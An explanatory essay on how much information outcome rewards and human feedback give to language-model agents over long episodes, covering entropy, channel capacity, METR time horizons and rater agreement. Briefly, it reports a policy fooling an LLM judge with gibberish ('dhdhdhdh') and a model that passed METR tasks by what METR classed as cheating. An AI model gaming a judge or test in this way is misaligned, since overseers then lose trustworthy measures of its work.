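# How much supervisory information human feedback supplies per long agent episode

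## Episodes, feedback and bits

A coding agent is a language model that can read and edit files, run commands and look at the results. Suppose a company asks one to restructure an old code base. The agent works for several hours, tries a plan, drops it, breaks something, repairs it and stops. A set of unit tests (small programs that check whether other code gives the right answers) then runs once and returns either pass or fail. If the agent is in training, that result may be the only feedback it gets for those hours of work.

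The case is realistic. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early days, described the company's Codex agent spending an hour on a job like this, in a passage from April 2026 that Willison (2026) quotes on his weblog. Karpathy gave two reasons why agents had improved so much at this work. Unit tests give a yes-or-no verdict on it, and businesses value it, so the labs put most of their people on it. A bare verdict is therefore clearly useful. But the people who build an agent also use feedback to tell it what they want, and for that purpose the size of the message matters, because one word has to sum up a judgement on a very long record.

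Language models read and write text in tokens, fragments about the length of a short word. An episode, or trajectory, is one complete run of an agent on a task, including the agent's reasoning, actions and observations. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts, and the training algorithm makes the tokens of high-scoring attempts more likely and those of low-scoring attempts less likely. An outcome reward is a single score given at the end of the episode. Process supervision labels or scores individual steps.

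In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Karpathy why process supervision had not taken over. Karpathy answered that a computer can easily compare a final answer with the answer key, but there is no obvious automatic way to score a partial solution. This is the problem of credit assignment, working out which steps of an episode caused its result. Labs try using language models to judge partial work, but a model trained against such a judge for long enough finds inputs that fool the judge. Karpathy recalled a judge that gave full marks to mathematics solutions that trailed off into "dhdhdhdh".

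### Feedback from tests and from people

Running a unit test takes very few resources, while human feedback takes a person's time, and this difference shapes what agents are good at. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answer. It is harder to apply where success is vaguely defined or takes a long time to appear, as in choosing a new research direction.

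Automatic tests still depend on human judgement, because somebody has to decide what they check and what a pass means. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested the model, it got through some tasks by what METR classed as cheating. METR estimated that the model could handle tasks of about 11.3 hours if those attempts counted as failures, and of more than 270 hours if they counted as successes.

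A reward model is a compromise between the two sources of feedback. Researchers train it on human judgements, then use it instead of people to score new episodes.

The worry about scarce feedback is older than language-model agents. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted people to define an agent's goal, rather than a hand-written formula. Their agents needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far too much for a person to score, and they concluded that the human feedback required had to fall by "several orders of magnitude". They asked contractors to choose the better of two clips, each one to two seconds long, then fitted a reward model to the answers and trained the agent against it. People judged less than 1% of what the agents did. On simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons nearly matched training on the true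 reward; on Atari games, 5,500 gave more mixed results. In *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021), Lu, Van Roy and colleagues observed that communications engineers had worked out the limits of information first and the computation afterwards, and that reinforcement learning seemed to have done the reverse. In October 2025 Karpathy told Patel that training on outcomes amounts to "sucking supervision through a straw". He gave the example of a mathematics problem with a hundred attempts, three of them right. Training makes every token in those three more likely, including the wrong turns. Christiano and colleagues were short of human time, whereas the verdict in Karpathy's example takes almost no effort to obtain but contains little information.

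### How long episodes are

Labs seldom publish the length of their training episodes, so the token figures are partly guesswork. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) collects the public figures. The first version of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that reasons at length before it answers, used about 12,000 tokens per problem on a mathematics competition, and the May 2025 version used about 23,000. Agents use far more. METR allowed OpenAI's o3 about 16 million tokens for each task in one of its test suites, including both what the model read and what it wrote. The essay gives 1 million output tokens as a reasonable guess, so the million-token episode is an informed estimate for a 2025 model.

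Some runs in 2026 are far larger. *One turn of our Claude Code agent used 3.57 billion tokens* (2026), by a developer who writes as rulestack, describes a single prompt to Anthropic's coding agent that set off 23 hours of work. Twenty-two long-lived helper agents used 2.34 billion of the 3.57 billion tokens. This is an extreme case, and such totals usually include text that agents reread at every step, so newly written text is probably a small fraction.

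The other way to measure length is by human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, at which the agent should succeed half the time. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so the horizon does not measure their own running time. In March 2026, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* gave METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours. In November, METR published a new suite of much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and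 that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

These numbers are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval around the 12 hours ran from 5.3 to 66. Cotra explains that the suite had few very long tasks, and often only a guess at how long people would need for them. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible systematic errors in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but would hardly change the doubling time. An hour is also not a constant unit of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

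Records from inside the companies are also mixed. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) describes agents that carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish only 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues from such data that horizons extrapolated from benchmarks, at 80% reliability, are 33 times as long as OpenAI sees internally and 41 times as long as Google sees. Much of the gap probably comes from the tasks, since METR's original suite consists of self-contained problems with clear criteria and ordinary research does not. The dispute matters less than it might for calculating how much information feedback supplies, because a pass-or-fail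 verdict at the end is the same size whether the task would take a person an afternoon or a week.

### Counting in bits

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Unlikely results carry more: a result with probability q conveys −log₂ q bits when it arrives. Entropy is the average of this over all the possible results, or equivalently the average number of bits needed to report which one occurred. If p is the pass rate, the probability that the current model succeeds at a given task, the entropy of the verdict is

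H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

| Pass rate p | Bits from a pass | Bits from a fail | Average per verdict, H(p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 3.32 | 0.47 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 6.64 | 0.08 |

At a pass rate of 0.99, a failure is very informative but happens only once in a hundred episodes, so about twelve verdicts supply one bit on average. The formula is symmetrical, so a task the model nearly always fails is just as uninformative. Karpathy's three successes in a hundred attempts give 0.19 bits per attempt.

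How much information a verdict carries also depends on what one already knows. With a 46% success rate, the verdict on an unknown task from OpenAI's pool would carry almost exactly 1 bit. But pass rates can differ widely between tasks. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that an agent built on GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and varied only on the rest. Someone who knows which task is running can therefore predict about two thirds of the verdicts with certainty, so the average verdict carries at most about a third of a bit.

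Mutual information is the number of bits one quantity reveals, on average, about another:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X),

where H(Y | X) is the uncertainty left in Y once X is known. It is zero when the two have nothing to do with each other, and it can never exceed the entropy of either.

Channel capacity applies the same idea to a noisy source of labels. It is the largest mutual information, per label, between the truth and the label, over all the ways of choosing what to ask. For a yes-or-no label that is wrong with probability e in both directions, the capacity is 1 − H(e). Christiano and colleagues built into their reward model the assumption that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. Half of those random answers come out right by luck, so e is 0.05 and the capacity is 0.71 bits. (The error rates of real reviewers on long episodes are a separate, empirical matter.)

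The data processing inequality is a theorem about what happens to a signal afterwards. If Z comes from Y alone, with no fresh input about X, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y).

Processing can make information easier to use, but it cannot add any. In the 700 robotics comparisons, raters had four possible answers (either clip, a tie, or unable to compare), so each query supplied at most 2 bits. That makes at most 1,400 bits in all, about as much as 175 characters of plain text. The reward model could then score any number of clips, but all those scores together would contain no more information about what the raters wanted than the 1,400 bits plus whatever the researchers had built in. A reward model that starts out as a language model has much more built in, because it has already been trained on a great deal of human writing. The true rewards in the robotics tasks were simple functions of distances,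 positions and velocities, which helps explain why so little feedback was enough.

### Three quantities under one name

When people say that feedback contains little information, they may mean any of three things.

"Bits of feedback" may refer to the information a label can carry. This is the label's entropy, which depends only on how unpredictable the label is. A pass-or-fail verdict has at most 1 bit, and a score from one to ten has at most 3.3. The familiar contrast with pretraining, where a model learns something from every token it predicts, is about this upper limit.

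They may mean the number of bits the label carries about the target, which is what the human designers want the agent to do. This is the mutual information between label and target, and it can be anywhere from zero to the entropy of the label. For example, a verdict decided by a fair coin toss has 1 bit of entropy but carries no information about what the designers want.

Or they may mean the bits that training stores in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. This is the mutual information between the final weights and everything that happened during training, useful or not.

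An invented example shows how they differ. Suppose the designers' wishes are settled except for whether the agent may delete files without asking. Both answers look equally likely, so exactly 1 bit is missing. The agent then runs 1,000 episodes and deletes a file without asking in every one. A reviewer who knows what the designers want and judges only that point gives the same verdict all 1,000 times. Flipping a coin for each episode gives random verdicts. A unit test passes half the episodes, for reasons unrelated to deleting files.

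| Source of the verdict | Bits one verdict can carry | Bits about the open question, all 1,000 verdicts | Bits stored by a model that memorises all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed reviewer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Coin | 1 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Unit test | 1 | 0 | 1,000 |

The reviewer's first verdict settles the question, and the other 999 repeat it. The unit test is perfectly accurate, and its bits are useful because they show whether the code works, but no number of them will settle the question about files. The coin column is more realistic than it looks. Karpathy told Patel that a language model can reproduce a random string after training on it once or twice, so a model can store noise in its weights.

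Bits about the target also differ in value. Lu and colleagues stress that information in reinforcement learning is a means to reward, not an end, so the benefit of each bit has to be weighed against what it takes to get it. The one bit about deleting files could easily matter more than a thousand bits about code style.

A one-bit verdict can also add far more than one bit of information to the model's weights. When the judge passes a million-token episode, the algorithm raises the probability of all the tokens the agent wrote, so the change in the weights depends on the whole text as well as the verdict. The extra information comes from the model's random choices and from what it read during the episode, not from the judge.

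## How many bits an end-of-episode reward can carry

Training combines a short verdict with a very long text, so the shortness of the verdict does not by itself settle how much the model can learn. The counting argument gives a limit that holds whatever the training algorithm does. Let S be the unknown thing that the feedback is supposed to reveal, such as the right answer to a problem. The agent produces an episode τ, the judge returns a verdict R, and the algorithm turns the two into a change in the weights, g. Taking the model's existing knowledge as given, the argument has four steps:

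1. The change g depends only on τ and R, so by the data processing inequality it cannot reveal more about S than they do: I(g; S) ≤ I(τ, R; S).
2. The information in the pair is the information in the episode plus whatever the verdict adds: I(τ, R; S) = I(τ; S) + I(R; S | τ).
3. If the agent wrote the episode without seeing S or anything that depends on S, the episode reveals nothing new about it, so I(τ; S) = 0.
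4. The verdict cannot add more than its own entropy, so I(R; S | τ) ≤ H(p), which is at most 1 bit.

This limit does not depend on the episode's length. *SRPO* (2026), which proposes a training method for long reasoning, writes it as O(1) bits per episode, compared with O(T) for feedback on every token of a T-token episode. *STRIDE* (2026) applies the same entropy bound to mathematical reasoning and notes that solutions with quite different mistakes get the same score.

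The verdict can also carry much less information than H(p). If a test fails at random, for instance because a server times out, part of the verdict's entropy is noise. *Policy Information Capacity* (2021) describes a way to measure the rest, as the mutual information between an agent's parameters and whether its episode was optimal.

### Guessing and being shown

In pretraining, the text supplies the right answer. After "The sky is", the text continues with "blue", and if the model had given that word a probability p, the word carries −log₂ p bits. A model trained on right-or-wrong verdicts has to produce a word itself, and it receives only a verdict on that word.

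| Probability of the right answer, p | Bits from being shown it | Average bits from a verdict, H(p) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 6.64 | 0.081 | 82 |
| 0.00001 | 16.6 | 0.00018 | about 92,000 |

The bottom row is roughly the position of an untrained model that picks a token from a vocabulary of 100,000.

When the probability of success is p = 0.00001, a pass carries 16.6 bits, exactly as much as being shown the answer. But a fail carries only 0.000014 bits, and nearly all attempts fail, so the average is still 0.00018 bits per attempt. The information is also concentrated in rare successes, which is a problem because a batch of 1,000 attempts contains no success 99% of the time. A 95% chance of seeing at least one success takes about 300,000 attempts, or 300 billion tokens at a million tokens per attempt.

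Showing a model the answer is only possible if someone already has it. A lab without the answer has to search for it, which takes 100,000 attempts on average at a pass rate of 1 in 100,000. The verdicts on all those attempts together carry about 18 bits, roughly as much as seeing the answer once.

On average, the right answer carries at least as much information as the verdict, because anyone who sees the answer can work out whether the guess was right. The two formulas seem to contradict this above p = 0.5. At 0.9, they give 0.15 bits for the answer and 0.47 for the verdict, but the first figure describes one particular outcome and the second is an average. If a model gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and samples its guess from them, the answer carries 1.49 bits on average and the verdict 0.91. With only two possible answers, the averages are equal.

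Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Karpathy, has made a version of this argument that centers on the pass rate. A verdict carries at least half a bit at any pass rate between about 11% and 89%, which is most of an ordinary axis from 0 to 1. Patel thinks that axis is misleading and that the pass rate belongs on a logarithmic one, where each tenfold gain takes up the same space. He takes scaling laws, the regularities by which models improve as computation grows, to imply that getting from 1 success in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 takes about as much computation as getting from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. There are five tenfold gains between 1 in 100,000 and certainty, and verdicts carry half a bit or more only during the last one.

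The weak point in Patel's argument is the choice of axis. The best-known scaling laws describe errors in predicting text, and pass rates on long tasks may not follow them. Near the top, the failure rate is arguably the better measure, and going from 90% to 99% to 99.9% is then two equal steps, because each cuts failures tenfold. The average information per verdict still falls, from 0.47 bits to 0.08 to 0.011. On either axis, verdicts are informative only in a middle band, so Patel's practical conclusion still holds. Pretraining has to bring the model into that band first, and the tasks should then get harder as the model improves. Games against an equally good opponent keep the model in the band automatically, because each side wins about half of them.

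For long agent tasks, the pass rate is probably easier to fix than the token cost. A lab can pick tasks that its model passes about half the time, but it still has to pay for all the tokens in each episode.

### Bits per token

In an Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay on the inefficiency of reinforcement learning, the philosopher Toby Ord calculates information in bits per token. GPT-3 used about 50,000 distinct tokens and GPT-4 about 100,000, so identifying one takes roughly 16 bits, the most a model can learn from a token of pretraining text. Once the model has learned token frequencies, the figure drops to about 11 bits. Well into training, when the model can also use the context, it is about 3.

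With outcome rewards, the number of bits per token is H(p) divided by the length of the episode in tokens, where p is the pass rate. Ord estimates less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens for the reasoning models of 2024 and 2025, and less than 1 bit per million tokens for agents on tasks at the edge of their ability. Even at a pass rate of 50%, a million-token episode yields 0.000001 bits per token, a three-millionth of the later pretraining figure. At a pass rate of 1%, it yields about 0.00000008 bits per token.

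Ord checks the figure of 3 bits per token against the size of GPT-4. He assumes the model has about 10¹² parameters, which hold some 3 × 10¹³ bits, and was trained on about 10¹³ tokens, which gives about 3 bits of storage per token. This match is weak evidence because it compares the capacity of the weights with the information available in the text, and doesn't measure what the model stored. Some of the 3 bits also can't be learned. Patel gives the example of a text that begins "Bob's favorite color is". The next word carries information, but no amount of training on it would help a model predict the favorite color of another Bob.

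Ord cautions that his figures are upper bounds, and that a higher bound does not guarantee that a model learns more. Information also differs in value, because whether the agent succeeded is nearly always relevant to its task, while the exact wording of a hasty internet comment rarely matters. He concedes that the argument may "carry a lot less weight" than it first appears to, but he still expects a ratio of a million to have practical effects.

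Ord guesses that the small number of bits limits how broadly a model improves. DeepMind's early game-playing agents became superhuman through reinforcement learning, but training on one Atari game usually interfered with learning another. Pretraining covered thousands of subjects that nobody had singled out, so a better model tended to be better at all of them. If Ord is right, models trained mostly on end-of-episode rewards will be very good at what the labs chose to train and will less often surprise people with abilities elsewhere. This hypothesis would explain why reinforcement learning succeeds despite the small number of bits, but the bit count neither proves it nor rules it out.

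The bit count also doesn't explain every claim about the returns on reinforcement learning. In related writing, Ord argued that matching the gain from 100 times more computation at the time of use takes roughly 10,000 times more training computation. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) finds the framing useful but the data limited. In any case, a constant handicap would not produce diminishing returns. If reinforcement learning always needed 10,000 times as much computation as pretraining, each further doubling would still yield as much as it does in pretraining. Returns get worse only if the bits per token keep falling, as they do when episodes get longer. If the length of an episode grows in proportion to the number of episodes so far, total computation grows with the square of that number, and 100 times the computation yields only 10 times as many verdicts.

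### What raises the ceiling

A reward with K possible levels carries at most log₂ K bits, so doubling the number of levels raises this maximum by only one bit. If a program is scored by how many of its 20 tests it passes, there are 21 possible scores. The score then carries at most 4.4 bits, and only when all 21 scores are equally likely. If the agent usually passes either all the tests or none, the score carries little more information than a pass/fail verdict.

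The same reasoning shows why storing a reward as a 32-bit number does not supply 32 useful bits. A 32-bit number that is always 0 or 1 still carries at most 1 bit. And where the reward really does vary, its last digits are usually noise. Suppose an agent has to make a program faster, and the reward is the measured running time. The programs it writes differ by about 20 milliseconds (the standard deviation), and repeated timings of the same program differ by about 1 millisecond. If both follow a bell curve, the measurement reveals

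½ log₂(1 + 20²/1²) ≈ 4.3 bits

about the program's true speed. To reach 32 bits, the timing error would have to be some four billion times smaller than the differences between programs. Ord raises the 32-bit reward himself, and doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits even from a good partial score.

A written comment can carry far more bits than a score. In *LLM-as-a-Coach*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) compare a score from one to ten with a comment of 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 150,000. The comment could carry up to 17,600 bits, more than 5,000 times as much as the score. They add that this figure is the channel's capacity and does not measure usable supervision. It treats all sequences of tokens as equally likely, and most of those sequences would be gibberish. At Ord's 3 bits per token, a readable comment of the same length would carry about 3,000 bits.

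Even those bits may not give the model new information. In some of the experiments, the coach that wrote the comments was a frozen copy of the model being trained, working from a list of criteria written by GPT-4o. By the data processing inequality, its comments could not add any information about good answers beyond what the model and the criteria already contained. Training on comments still worked slightly better than training on scores. On a test of open-ended requests, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B went from 78.1 to 80.0 with comments and to 79.2 with scores, a gap of less than one point despite a 5,000-fold difference in capacity. The advantage probably came from putting existing information into a form that training could use.

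Labs can also collect several verdicts on the same task. Many train with GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of attempts at one problem and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. A group of k attempts supplies at most k × H(p) bits, so 64 attempts at a 50% pass rate can supply at most 64 bits. They also use 64 times as many tokens as one attempt, so the bits per token do not change.

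For a problem with a single right answer, the limit is much lower, because attempts that end in the same answer must get the same verdict. If the 64 attempts contain 8 different answers, there are only nine possible results, because either one of the eight is right or none is. The group then supplies at most log₂ 9, or 3.2 bits. Open-ended agent tasks lose less information this way, since two agents can restructure a code base differently and pass or fail for separate reasons. Picking the best of N attempts takes less work than marking all of them, and it carries at most log₂ N bits, or 4 bits for a choice among 16.

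Scoring individual steps raises the one-bit limit, because T yes-or-no labels can carry up to T bits. The one-bit limit therefore comes from rewarding only the outcome, not from reinforcement learning itself. But more labels do not always carry more information. For example, if a monitor approves all 500 steps of every episode, its labels provide no information. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) argues that learning is hard when information is sparse, which is not the same as rewards being sparse.

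Learning also doesn't speed up in proportion to gains in capacity. *SRPO* says that distillation, in which a model learns to match a teacher's probabilities at every token, provides T times more supervision for an episode of T tokens, and that this translates directly into efficiency. But the saving it gives is 10 to 100 times fewer training steps, which is less than the increase in capacity for any episode longer than 100 tokens, and far less for long ones.

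### The verdict and the gradient

A more technical objection concerns the change in the weights. In its simplest form, the update after one episode is

g = (R − b) × ∇ log π(τ).

The baseline b is typically an average reward. The last part, the gradient, is a list with one number for every weight in the model, and it gives the direction in which to move the weights to make the episode τ more likely. The gradient has billions of entries and depends on every token the agent wrote, but that does not mean the update carries information in proportion to the length of the episode.

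The algorithm can calculate the whole gradient from the episode and the old weights before the judge has looked at the episode. With b at 0.5, a pass then multiplies the gradient by 0.5 and a fail multiplies it by −0.5. The verdict only selects one of these two possible updates, so it supplies at most 1 bit.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, count the same way. They treat the text of the attempts as mostly noise and the k × H(R) bits of reward as all the relevant information. They offer this as a reason why training can succeed while adjusting so few parameters. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) derives a related limit geometrically. In a simplified model of early training on a fixed set of episodes, a reward-only signal tends to change the language model's internal representation in very few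 directions, and training the model to predict written critiques changes the representation in some of the others.

Attempts without rewards can still contain useful signal, however, contrary to what Morris and colleagues hold. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models on rewards assigned by coin toss. They prove that such a reward has zero mutual information with whether the answer was correct, yet some models improved. One saved version of the open model OLMo-2 started at 13.5% on arithmetic word problems and gained an average of 26.8 points over eight runs, four of which ended between 59% and 77.5%. The effect is erratic, though, and across twelve versions from the same stage of training, the average result ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8.

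This is consistent with the bound, which limits information about S, not improvement. But it shows that a model can get much better at a task without learning anything from the judge. Mao and colleagues looked for the source of the improvement by replacing the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, the score of a later version of the model rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. When they also removed the instruction, the score never rose above 23%. The prompt apparently brought out a skill the model already had, and chance updates sometimes made that skill more reliable.

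A mathematics question fully determines its answer, so the answer has zero entropy once the question is known. In the strict sense, a verdict on the answer adds no information to the question, even if the model can't work the answer out. The probabilities in the counting argument therefore have to represent the uncertainty of a reasoner with limited computing ability, which makes bits a looser measure for mathematics and code than the formulas suggest. For the designers' wishes, the count applies in its ordinary sense, because usually no amount of computation on the task description would reveal, for example, whether they mind the agent deleting files.

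### What the agent observes

The third step of the counting argument assumed that the agent saw nothing that depends on S. A coding agent does see such information, since much of a long episode may be text from the computer. The term I(τ; S) is then no longer zero and can reach thousands of bits. The bound still holds for the other term, so it limits only what the reward adds to what the agent has already seen.

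Sometimes the reward adds almost nothing. If the agent ran the same unit tests just before it stopped and saw them all pass, anyone who has read the episode can predict the reward, and H(R | τ) is close to zero. The test output had already supplied most of the information. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) argues on these grounds that the single-number reward is the bottleneck. Many coding environments already return runtime errors and lists of failing tests, but training on the reward alone leaves that text out of the learning signal. The paper proposes showing the model this feedback and having it reconsider each token it wrote.

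These observations are mostly about the world. An error message shows how the code behaves but seldom what the designers want. But if a project's guidelines forbid deleting database files without approval, an agent that reads them learns something about the target without any label.

Lu and colleagues' *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* treats reward as a function of the agent's actions and observations. The function expresses preferences the designer has already settled, so the agent is uncertain only about its environment and learns everything from observations. Human feedback on long episodes often has to convey part of the reward function itself, to an agent that may already understand the code base perfectly well.

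Their principle that information is only a means to reward carries over to both cases. They quote Howard's 1966 remark that if losing all one's assets on the stock market and having whale steak for supper are equally probable, news of either carries the same information. An agent that seeks all available information may spend its lifetime on irrelevant bits, and they cite an experiment in which a noisy television captured the attention of a curious agent. They propose that the designer choose a "learning target" for the agent, a piece of knowledge that takes a modest number of bits to acquire and is enough to act nearly as well as possible. An agent needs at most 10 bits to identify which of 1,000 known arcade games it is playing. For a robot that might have to work in any physical setting, a complete description of the environment would take an intractable number of bits, so the choice of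 what to learn matters much more.

By this standard, the million-to-one ratio compares different kinds of information. A million tokens of forum posts carry perhaps 3 million bits, but possibly none of them show whether the agent's changes to a particular code base work. A verdict carries at most one bit, but that bit is about whether the changes work. Beren Millidge's *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) accepts the bit count and explains the success of reinforcement learning in much this way. The ceiling becomes a serious obstacle when the agent still has a lot to learn that only verdicts can teach it. A million episodes of a million tokens each would produce a trillion tokens of text, but their verdicts would carry at most 125 kilobytes of information.

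## How many bits a human judgement carries

The limits described so far apply even to a judge who never makes mistakes. Human reviewers' mistakes reduce the information in each label, but reviewers can also give richer feedback than pass or fail.

### What each form of feedback can carry

| Form of feedback | Episodes to review | Most bits it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 1 | 1 |
| Choice of the better of two | 2 | 1 |
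| Rating from one to five | 1 | 2.3 |
| Ranking of 4 | 4 | 4.6 |
| Ranking of 16 | 16 | 44 |
| Yes-or-no label on each of 500 steps | 1 | 500 |
| Written comment of 200 tokens | 1 | about 600 |

A choice between two episodes carries at most one bit, the same as a verdict on one episode, but the reviewer has to read both, so the choice supplies at most half a bit per episode. K episodes can be in K! different orders (K × (K − 1) × … × 1), so a ranking carries at most log₂ K! bits. For three or more episodes, that is less than one bit per pair. Four episodes make six pairs, with 64 possible sets of answers, but only 24 of these are consistent orders. The rest contain a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

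Developers sometimes discard part of the feedback they collect. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes early work in which people compared two answers on an eight-point scale, from much worse to much better. A rating on that scale can carry up to 3 bits, but the developers trained the reward model only on which answer was better, which carries at most 1 bit.

The figure for the comment uses Ord's estimate of 3 bits per token of readable text, but how many of those bits concern the target is unknown. Suppose a reviewer writes, "At step 212 you deleted the backup. Ask before you do that." Picking out one step in 500 takes about 9 bits, and the second sentence may settle a question that a verdict would not address. Most of the remaining bits reflect the reviewer's choice of words. A page of general praise uses far more tokens and may contain nothing specific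 to the episode. Something, usually a language model, then has to turn the comment into a change in the weights, and it can misinterpret the comment.

*On the Informativeness of Supervision Signals* (Sucholutsky, Battleday and colleagues, 2022) gives some evidence from image labelling on when richer labels are worth the effort. It compares hard labels, which name one class ("dog"), with soft labels, which spread probability over several ("probably a dog, possibly a wolf"), by counting the facts like "x is closer to y than to z" that a learner can read off each kind. For 100 images in 10 classes, its formulas give 9,900 such facts from hard labels and 54,000 from soft ones. These facts overlap heavily, since the 100 hard labels carry at most 332 bits. The formulas predict that soft labels help most when there are few examples or many classes, and that hard labels do about as well when examples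 are plentiful.

Tests with over a million human judgements of small photographs mostly supported this. Moderately soft labels worked better than hard ones, but the advantage shrank when people had to rate each picture against all ten classes, which produced the noisiest labels. With 80 training pictures per class, labels that averaged about 50 people's choices cut the prediction error (cross-entropy) from 1.80 to 1.67. However, softening the hard labels by formula, with no further human input, cut it to 1.73 or 1.71, depending on the amount of softening. More than half of that gain therefore probably didn't come from information people supplied.

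Some reviewers can give only a partial answer, which is likely when a long episode touches several specialities. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) considers experts who can rule out one option but can't pick the right one, such as a cardiologist who knows only that an illness isn't cardiovascular. Ruling out one of four equally likely options provides log₂(4/3), or about 0.42 bits, compared with 2 bits for naming the right one. For an AI system that gets 80% of four-option questions right, it takes about 3.5 times as many partial answers as full answers to measure its accuracy equally precisely.

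### The capacity of an unreliable label

Let X be the right answer to a yes-or-no question and Y the reviewer's label, which is wrong at random with probability e. The mutual information is H(Y) − H(Y | X). Once X is known, the only uncertainty left in Y is whether the reviewer slipped, so H(Y | X) = H(e). The other term, H(Y), is at most 1 bit, and it reaches 1 when both answers are equally likely. The capacity is therefore

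C = 1 − H(e).

| Error rate e | H(e) | Capacity in bits | Labels per bit, at best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 8.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 34 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | – |

A label that is right 70% of the time carries only 0.12 bits of information, because nobody knows which labels are wrong, and identifying them would take another 0.88 bits per label. When accuracy is near 50%, halving a reviewer's edge over guessing cuts the information to about a quarter.

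Capacity is also a best case. If 90% of episodes are fine, a reviewer with an error rate of 0.2 supplies only 0.10 bits per verdict, because most verdicts concern episodes that were probably fine anyway. (Sucholutsky and colleagues allow for noise more generously, by multiplying the count of facts by 1 − e. That would leave half the information in labels decided by coin toss, where the capacity is zero.)

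### Agreement and accuracy

Researchers seldom know how often reviewers are wrong, because that would require the right answers. They usually report how often reviewers agree. If two reviewers err independently, each with probability e, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

a = (1 − e)² + e², so e = ½(1 − √(2a − 1)).

Recently reported agreement rates range from 56% to 92.6%. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people who judged which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed 56% of the time. *TaP* (2025) reports close to 80% agreement for choices between two AI responses. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their own comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 cases, and in 17 of 29 cases where their first preference had been slight. The highest rate is from *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*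 (2026), in which three experts reviewed 25 records of AI agents doing science and agreed 92.6% of the time. But they were checking labels that a language model had already produced, which is easier than finding the faults themselves.

| Judgement | Agreement | Implied e | Bits per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which argument persuades more | 56% | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Own slight preference, repeated | 59% | 0.29 | 0.13 |
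| Own preference, repeated | 68% | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Which AI response is better | about 80% | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| Labels on AI scientists' records | 93% | 0.04 | 0.77 |

The figures in the last two columns hold only if errors are independent and both answers are equally common. They are even rougher for the repeated preferences and for *TaP*, where people could also declare a tie.

Raters agree less when the responses they compare are closer in quality. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three raters per item compared conversations with simulated dementia patients. Their agreement, measured by kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.52 overall and 0.78 where one system was clearly better. This matters for training because a model's attempts at the same task may become more alike as it improves, which would leave people with mostly slight preferences to report.

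Ratings can fall even further below their ceiling, which is 2.3 bits for a five-point scale. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), 16 experts gave scores on such a scale, and the average correlation between pairs of experts was only 0.158. If each score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve, each score carries about 0.12 bits. This is about as much as a yes-or-no label that is wrong 30% of the time.

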